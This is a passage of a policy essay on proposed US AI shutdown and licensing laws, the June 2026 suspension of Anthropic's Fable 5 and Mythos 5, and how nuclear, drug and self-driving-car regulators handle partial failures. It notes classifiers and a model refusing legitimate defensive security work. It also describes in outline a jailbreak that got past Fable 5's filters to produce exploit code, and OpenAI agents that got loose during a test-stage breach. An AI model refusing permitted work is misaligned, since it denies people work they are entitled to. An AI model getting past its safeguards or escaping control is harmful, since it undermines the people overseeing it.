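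The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is broader and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A Senate draft would create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

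Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill written by Anthropic. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above a high threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a much stricter plan from Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, which is an outline rather than a bill. Every AI company would need a public charter, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

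| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Proof | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing paper | A licensing authority | A plan to deploy, or perhaps develop, a highly capable model | The developer shows that it meets safety standards | Left to lawmakers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A serious incident, such as loss of control, outside structured testing | The department's finding | The usual court review of agency decisions |
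| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary's finding | The usual court review of agency decisions |
| Senate draft | The federal government, with the extent of its power undecided | The release of a model judged unsafe | Undecided | A challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Commerce must persuade the judge | Built in, because the judge decides first |
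| Jayapal's charter plan | Congress for companies worth at least $1 billion, a new authority for the rest, and inspectors for shutdowns | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | The company demonstrates safety in a government facility | Not yet specified |

The proposals differ most in whether a model keeps running while its shutdown is disputed. If an agency can order the shutdown itself, the model stops before the company goes to court. If the agency needs a judge's approval first, the model runs until the judge rules. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the difference may be smaller than it looks, but the agency would still need evidence to show the judge. That requirement protects a company from an official who is mistaken or has a grudge, but it also makes a dangerous model harder to stop when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually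 is in the first days after an incident.

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. It is unclear how that would affect the Food and Drug Administration, which can already order the recall of a dangerous medical device. If the hospital's assistant were such a device, the agency might be able to recall the assistant but not suspend the model that caused the fault.

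None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, and that Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passes.

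### Should AI developers need a licence?

The best argument for a licence is that it requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before release, rather than leaving the government to show that it is dangerous, often after it has reached the public. This matters most for models with published weights, since no regulator can recall them afterwards. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, has endorsed Jayapal's plan, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business.

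A licence can also have conditions that fall due in stages. A regulator could let a company serve 10,000 users, ask for an audit, and then allow a million. If the audit was late, the company would stay at 10,000, and the regulator would not have to prove an emergency or end the deployment or licence.

The comparison with drugs and nuclear power is limited, because regulators in those fields have measurements that most people accept. A drug maker, for example, can run a trial with an agreed outcome measure. AI developers have not agreed on what counts as a sufficient safeguard, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A licensing authority set up now might have to approve models on evidence it could not properly interpret, and the public might trust the approval more than the evidence justified.

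Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued against licences because they could concentrate power in the few companies able to get one. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while a university or a small firm may not. The 2023 licensing paper itself acknowledged that regulation might entrench large companies and that regulators might come to serve the industry. Requiring licences only for the most expensive models would reduce this problem, but small firms could then find it hard to grow past the limit.

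A licence also gives the government leverage over matters other than safety. If Anthropic had needed a federal licence to operate during its dispute with the Pentagon, the administration could have made a much stronger threat. Jayapal's plan would tie the charter to union recognition, the make-up of company boards and the ownership of other businesses. People may want those rules for good reasons, but they would make it harder to tell whether a company lost its charter because its models were unsafe.

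A licensing scheme could cover only the release of models above a high capability threshold, as a middle option between licensing every AI company and licensing none. The regulator would publish the reasons for its decisions, and companies would have access to a quick appeal. This would not solve the problem of measurement, but fewer companies would be affected by it.

### Emergencies and partial failures

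Three failures show how differently these schemes would work. In the first, a developer completes three of its four required audits. In the second, a hospital assistant gives 2,000 unsafe answers and 20 patients are seriously injured. The third is the July breach of Hugging Face.

The missing audit would not justify an emergency order under any of the bills. The FRONTIER Act would at least make an audit compulsory, so the developer would have broken a legal duty. Anthropic's draft would require regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The Kill Switch Act mainly concerns the ability to shut a system down. A company that failed to maintain that ability could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, which can grow with the length of the failure, but the penalty would not apply to a late audit of anything else. Under Jayapal's plan, executives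 would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which should reveal the missing audit quickly. But charters need reapproval only every ten years, and a vote in Congress would be a clumsy way to deal with one late audit.

The 20 injured patients fall below Anthropic's threshold of 50, and even 100 would not meet it, because the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system's escape. These injuries would probably not count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act either. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, an authority could order the supplier to correct the answers within 15 working days and restrict the assistant if the supplier did not. If the unsafe answers all concerned one blood thinner, removing advice about that drug might be enough.

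The Hugging Face breach helped prompt the Kill Switch Act, which might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this threshold would exclude a new model in its first months, when its faults are least well known. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules and might be able to narrow these gaps, but it could not easily override an exemption in the bill.

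The FRONTIER Act fits this case better because it covers internal use and development. Commerce would still need to find an imminent catastrophic risk. It might have been able to do so while the agents were loose, but this would have been much harder two weeks later, when OpenAI had contained them and the question was whether its controls would fail again.

An emergency test is poorly suited to the risk of recurrence. Suppose a developer has a 40 per cent chance of another serious breach in the next year. That would worry most regulators, but the breach is not imminent on any particular day, so a regulator might never gain the power to act. A regulator could use repeated failures as evidence of danger, but the bills' emergency triggers do not mention a developer's record.

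States could fill part of this gap with fines for smaller failures, but some of the proposals would limit state regulation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite, according to a summary, would keep state laws that give more protection. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same subjects. If Congress took over regulation from the states, it would need penalties and restrictions for ordinary failures as well as a power to stop catastrophes.

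Without the power to set deadlines and restrictions, a regulator faced with a worrying but limited failure would have to either do nothing or declare an emergency. An agency under public pressure may well declare one, and the company would then lose a whole model over a fault that those measures could have dealt with.

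## Was the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 proportionate?

On the public evidence, the suspension was probably not proportionate. The US government had a reasonable case for briefly pausing Fable 5 while experts checked a report that its safeguards had failed. Stopping two models worldwide for eighteen days is much harder to justify, because the known failure was narrow, and weaker models that stayed on sale could apparently do the same things. But this judgement relies heavily on the account of Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute and has a lot of money at stake. The government published little of its evidence, and secret intelligence could change the answer.

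Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to stop users from accessing the model's dangerous abilities.

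| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
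| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic had not missed a deadline or broken the terms of a licence. The executive order was voluntary and, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) points out, gave the government no way to stop a release. The closest thing to a staged safety obligation was the premise of the launch, that a model this capable could be released to the public only with strong safeguards. Amazon's report suggested that those safeguards had partly failed.

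### How an order about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

Export controls let the government require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. American law also counts sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, used both rules in his letter of 12 June, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

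The order took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies build a model into their own software, where a foreign employee may be using it without Anthropic knowing that the person exists.

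The worldwide stop seems to have been deliberate. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official describes a call that night in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

If so, export control was an odd tool for the government to choose. Read literally, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass but barred a British hospital from using the model to fix its software. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence.

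### What the government said

Lutnick's letter gave a reason but no supporting facts. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. As far as press accounts show, he did not mention the bypass.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials with concerns on the Thursday evening and Friday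 morning. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)).

There may have been a further reason for the suspension. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would explain the wording of Lutnick's letter better than the bypass does. But Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass, and nobody has published evidence for the suspicion.

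In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. Amazon shared its report on Thursday night and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation of the report itself took less than a day.

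### What Anthropic said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find these flaws without any bypass. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have such narrow gaps, so treating one gap as grounds for a recall would stop almost all new releases.

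Anthropic wanted the government to have a statutory power to act, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

By 30 June Anthropic had tested the claim about other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The later post also disclosed, as the first had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic still called all of this "routine defensive cybersecurity work", because every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But when Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's filters should block, it included the automatic writing of exploits. By Anthropic's own standard, the filters had missed something they were supposed to catch, even if it did little harm.

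Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was far out of line with its contents. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask. She is a more independent source than Anthropic, although Anthropic showed her the report.

The two sides also disagree about Friday's phone calls. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the first call came at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. On the source's account, Anthropic's cure period was those 90 minutes, and nobody had described the fault it was supposed to fix. The officials' account implies that the company had longer and spent the time arguing. In Politico's account, which falls somewhere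 between the two, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

### How large was the failure?

Anthropic and the government were assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had unlocked, which was almost nothing an attacker could not get elsewhere. That would probably score zero on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, the concern is what the model could do without its safeguard, whether or not anyone has unlocked those capabilities yet.

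The government's view had some merit on the Friday. Few people outside Amazon and Anthropic had had much time to test how far the technique went. If it had unlocked everything Mythos could do, the harm might have been enormous, and losing a new chatbot for a few days would have been minor by comparison. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic flatly denies this, and Moussouris's reading of the report does not support it.

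The argument for keeping Fable 5 offline weakened with each day of testing. Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily, and comparing Fable 5 with weaker models takes less than two weeks. Once testers could see that the technique produced nothing that GPT-5.5 would not also produce, the size of the failure no longer justified keeping the whole model offline, though it might still have justified a filter.

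Anthropic's most quoted number is the "hundreds of millions of people" to whom it had deployed the model. This probably counts everyone with access, as Fable 5 was only three days old. Wide access makes a suspension more disruptive, but it also gives more attackers a chance to try the bypass. Three days after launch is about the least disruptive time to stop a model. Few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. If the hospital's supplier had moved its assistant to Fable 5 on 10 June, it could have moved back on 13 June to a model it had already tested, which would have been much easier than moving back in December.

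The suspension of Mythos 5 is the hardest part to defend as a response to the bypass. Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, and its users were organisations that Anthropic had picked (around 50 of them, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). A public jailbreak did not make those organisations less trustworthy. Only a concern about the users themselves would explain the suspension. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. If that was the reason, the government could have asked Anthropic to remove those partners and let the others keep access.

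The government also had a milder option for Fable 5. The model already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the government could have asked Anthropic to send all security work there until the review was over. This would have been clumsy, because a request to fix code looks like ordinary programming and Anthropic might have had to reroute most programming as well. But people could have kept using Fable 5 to write reports or study chemistry papers.

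### Would it happen again?

The same technique probably won't work again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic did not give the number of trials, so the figure is hard to judge, and attackers can keep trying.

Another bypass is almost certain to turn up. Anthropic said so when it launched the model, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, even after thousands of hours of testing before launch. The likelihood of a serious bypass and how fast Anthropic would notice it matter more than whether another bypass turns up. The classifier helps less with this than more routine measures, such as keeping customer data for 30 days so that staff can investigate, monitoring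 jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and inviting outside researchers to submit what they find.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when Commerce stopped the model. By Anthropic's own account, which would favour the company if accurate, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found the company's first changes inadequate and had asked for more. Both statements could be true, because a very strong filter may still be too weak for a model with Mythos's capabilities. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell how much safer the extra fixes made the model.

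Anthropic admits that its fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company promised to reduce these false alarms but gave no figure for them. They matter most to defenders, whose work often resembles an attacker's. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators noted that the company breached by OpenAI's models in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American model had refused its requests. The new classifier may likewise keep defenders from fixing some flaws in time, which would offset part of the risk it removes.

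### The terms of return

Commerce restored access in two steps. The letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), restored access to Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 came back first although it was the less protected model, but its users were easier to vet.

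The letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to deal proactively with security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to the New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

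This is conditional reinstatement, which has clear advantages as a way to end a suspension. Users got the model back, and the government kept leverage over the company without having to prove an emergency every day. But the terms reporters have described include no dates, pass marks or cure period. If Anthropic reported a misuse campaign three weeks late, nobody could say whether that was a breach, or whether Commerce would respond with a phone call or another shutdown. And because a change in "circumstances" is enough on its own to justify another suspension, Anthropic could have its models suspended again even if it kept every promise.

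In its own post, Anthropic made more specific promises, including early access to models and their safeguards for government testers, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It is unclear whether Commerce could bring back the controls if Anthropic failed to keep one of these promises. Anthropic had good reason not to press the point, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of the government switching off its models again could hinder the sale.

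### Could Commerce lawfully do this?

Lawyers had serious doubts about the suspension's legal basis. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets Commerce inform a single company that it needs a licence because of a military intelligence risk. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this use of them was new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told industry that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

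The military intelligence rule names particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence, but doubts that this risk can be extended to someone like a Canadian bookkeeper.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order within weeks, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful. A short suspension can escape review this way even if it was unlawful, and the suspended company has little reason to start another dispute with a department that can suspend it again.

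### What others made of it

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their view that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that Chinese models were only months behind and that the order had disarmed defenders for no good reason. Many signatories were not neutral, since they would have wanted the model for their own work, but they also know better than most people what an attacker can already do.

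In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi agrees that there was no real jailbreak, but argues that the White House needs the power to order a model like Fable offline for a good reason, and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. A voluntary pause of a few days would have lost the company some revenue and embarrassed it, but would quite possibly have avoided the order. However, a company can sensibly decide whether to pause only if it knows what the problem is and what would end the pause.

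In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before it acted, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. In their August letter, the senators asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness, and either of those from an ability too dangerous to release. They also asked for deadlines and a route of appeal.

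The senators warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that developers would become less open with the government (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). That would harm safety, because officials depend on developers and their partners to report failures like this one. Developers did take notice of the order. On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

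## How do other licensed industries judge partial failures?

Regulators in other licensed industries rarely revoke a permission permanently over one failure. They usually restrict or suspend it and tell the holder what it must do to get it back. A company that hides a failure is much more likely to face a severe response. Regulators differ most in how they measure danger. American nuclear inspectors can estimate the risk from a broken pump numerically, while California's regulator of self-driving cars relies mainly on judgement. Withdrawing a permission can also take years. One drug stayed on sale in the United States for four years after the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit had failed.

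### Cruise and California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage of introducing self-driving cars. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them to the public. To carry passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, received its first permit to carry paying passengers without a safety driver from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). As the CPUC announced, the permit covered 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and never in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let Cruise expand. San Francisco applied for a rehearing. In its application, published by the county's transport authority,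 SFCTA (2023), the city complained that driverless cars had driven over fire hoses or otherwise obstructed emergency crews more than 50 times, and that the commission had set no conditions in response. A week after the resolution, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

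The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV (2023) gave two reasons in its order on the testing permit. First, the car had moved again after stopping and dragged the pedestrian, which suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian. Second, when Cruise met officials the day after the crash, it showed them a video that ended at the first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the rest of the video on 13 October. It considered the omission itself a danger to the public, because officials could not judge the safety of cars whose behaviour they did not know about.

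One bad trip would count for little by Maple Flock's ratio, but the cars shared their software, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of them to update it, as Newsday reported. The shared software is also why the DMV suspended the driverless testing permit, even though the crash had happened under the deployment permit. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and the suspension had no set length. The company had to complete a list of steps before it could return.

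The penalties all concerned what Cruise had told regulators:

- The CPUC collected $112,500. Cruise first offered $75,000, and CPUC asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full facts. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise eventually paid that maximum.
- NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, imposed a $1.5 million penalty. It also required a plan for better crash reports, regular data on Cruise's operations and quarterly meetings for two years.
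- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false report in order to influence an investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a three-year agreement under which Cruise admitted the offence and paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the agreement.

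In the federal case, Cruise tried to play the full video to NHTSA on a call, but a technical fault stopped it before the dragging. That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video and a written report that omitted the dragging. The next version of the report, ten days later, omitted it too. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no deliberate plan to mislead them. Cruise nevertheless accepted the criminal charge. It seems right that sending the video did not excuse the report, because a customer or regulator who receives thousands of files can easily miss the one that matters.

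The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits probably hurt far more. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, and in December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the considerable time and resources it would need. The suspension may have been only one cause of that commercial decision. It is also unclear whether full disclosure would have saved the permits, since the DMV considered the cars' behaviour a sufficient reason on its own.

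### What California changed in 2026

California's old rule on deployed autonomous cars dealt with suspending or revoking a permit (California Code of Regulations, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*). In April 2026 the state adopted rules that add milder sanctions, which the California DMV calls targeted operational restrictions in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

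The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for deployed cars, lets the department reduce a company's fleet, area or hours of operation, or require a person in each car, when the problem does not call for a full suspension. The company can ask the department to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem, and the department must do so once it is satisfied. If these rules had applied in August 2023, the DMV could have ordered Cruise to halve its fleet.

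The rules also treat urgent problems differently from others. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit for problems such as a late answer to an information request or incorrect data in a report. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days gets one before the sanction starts. The DMV can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can then get a hearing within 21 days of asking, but the sanction stays in force until the hearing. If the DMV acts because of an open federal recall, the suspension covers only the recalled cars.

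California now keeps a better record of small failures by driverless cars. Since July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. This should help officials notice a recurring fault before someone is badly hurt. But the rules do not specify how many notices justify a restriction, or how much the fleet should then be cut.

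### How nuclear inspectors measure a failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does attach numbers to most failures its inspectors find at power reactors. It estimates how much the failure raised the yearly chance of core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel, and gives it a colour:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
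| White | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The thresholds are ten times stricter for failures that could release a large amount of radioactive material early in an accident. Failures in areas such as emergency planning and security have separate scales, because their severity can't sensibly be expressed as a chance of core damage.

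Suppose that a reactor normally has a yearly core-damage risk of 2 in 100,000, and that the risk rises to 8 in 100,000 while a backup pump is broken. (These numbers are invented.) If the pump is broken for three months, the calculation is:

(8 − 2) in 100,000 × 0.25 years = 1.5 in 100,000

That is a yellow finding, but if the operator had noticed the broken pump after one month, the result would have been 0.5 in 100,000, which is white. If nobody knows when a part broke, analysts commonly assume it broke halfway between the last successful test and the discovery, so an operator that tests often gets a better colour for the same broken pump.

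This method counts danger that caused no harm, so the finding is yellow even if the pump was never used during the three months.

The NRC also has a rule for late tests, the closest parallel in these industries to the hospital's missing audit. Under the standard conditions in reactor licences, an operator that discovers it has missed a routine equipment test has up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to do it. If it takes more than 24 hours, it must assess the risk. If it still does not do the test, it must treat the equipment as broken. The licence then allows a fixed time for repair, which is normally 72 hours for one of a plant's emergency generators, before the reactor has to shut down.

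The extra time makes sense because equipment that has passed dozens of routine tests will probably pass the next one. A hospital can't assume that a new AI assistant will pass its first independent audit.

### From one finding to a shutdown

After giving each failure a colour, the NRC combines the colours in what it calls the action matrix. It places each reactor in one of five columns, and its response gets stronger from left to right. The table slightly simplifies the conditions for each column.

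| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites | Checks that the operator has found the cause and fixed it |
| 3 | One yellow, or three whites in related areas | Also checks how far the same weakness extends into other parts of the plant |
| 4 | One red, several yellows, two seriously weakened areas, or one that stays weak for more than a year | Inspects the plant's management and safety culture, and may issue orders |
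| 5 | The NRC judges overall performance unacceptable | Does not permit the reactor to operate |

Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, reached the fourth of the five columns in the NRC's action matrix. In March 2013 a temporary crane collapsed while workers were moving a generator part that weighed more than 500 tons. The accident killed one worker, injured eight and damaged electrical equipment that both reactors used. In June 2014 the NRC issued a yellow finding for each reactor, which was enough to place them in column 3. Inspections then revealed more than 100 previously unknown defects in the plant's flood barriers. The NRC issued another yellow finding for these defects in January 2015, and in March it moved both reactors to column 4. They returned to column 1 in June 2018.

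The plant spent more than three years in the last column before shutdown, and the NRC let it keep producing electricity under heavy inspection. The crane accident and the leaky flood barriers were different kinds of failure, so a judge applying Maple Flock might have treated them as two isolated breaches. The matrix adds them together because one badly run organisation can produce many different faults. The example also shows that careful measurement can be too slow for AI. The first yellow finding took 15 months, and an AI developer might have replaced its model twice in that time.

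Column 5 depends on judgement. The NRC's manual gives examples such as several significant violations, or managers who repeatedly fail to stop earlier problems from coming back. No reactor appears to have reached it since the scheme began in 2000. Reactors do shut down for safety reasons, but usually because a licence condition with a time limit requires it. (In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight process, so the details may change.)

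The NRC punishes dishonesty separately, outside the colour scale. In late 2001 it wanted operators to inspect for certain cracks by 31 December. The operator of Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, persuaded it to allow a few more weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in its steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining intact. The reactor stayed shut for two years. In 2006 the operator accepted responsibility for false statements its employees had made to the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million. Anyone who grants an extra month for a late audit should probably check the reasons given for the delay as carefully as the audit itself.

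### Makena and the slow way out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to drugs that treat serious conditions. This lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as an effect on a measurement likely to predict a real benefit, but the FDA usually requires a further trial to confirm that benefit. Patients therefore receive the drug before the evidence is complete, much as the hospital's assistant reached six wards before its audit.

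In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 37 per cent of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those who got a placebo. The results of the required second trial, of about 1,700 women, arrived in March 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common in the two groups, at 11.0 per cent with the drug and 11.5 per cent without it. Serious complications in newborns were no rarer with the drug.

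In October 2019, outside advisers to the FDA voted nine to seven in favour of withdrawing the drug Makena. A year later, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it. The company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and this time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market. The drug could stay on sale until the FDA withdrew its approval on 6 April 2023.

The company argued that the second trial might have missed a benefit for women at high risk of premature birth, because most women in the trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk. AI suppliers will recognise this argument. The company wanted to keep selling Makena to high-risk women while it ran another study. It could have been right about the benefit, since testing the wrong population can make a product look better or worse than it is. But the FDA saw no good evidence of a benefit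 in any group, and a company can nearly always propose one more study. If each proposal kept the drug on sale, the condition attached to its approval would mean very little.

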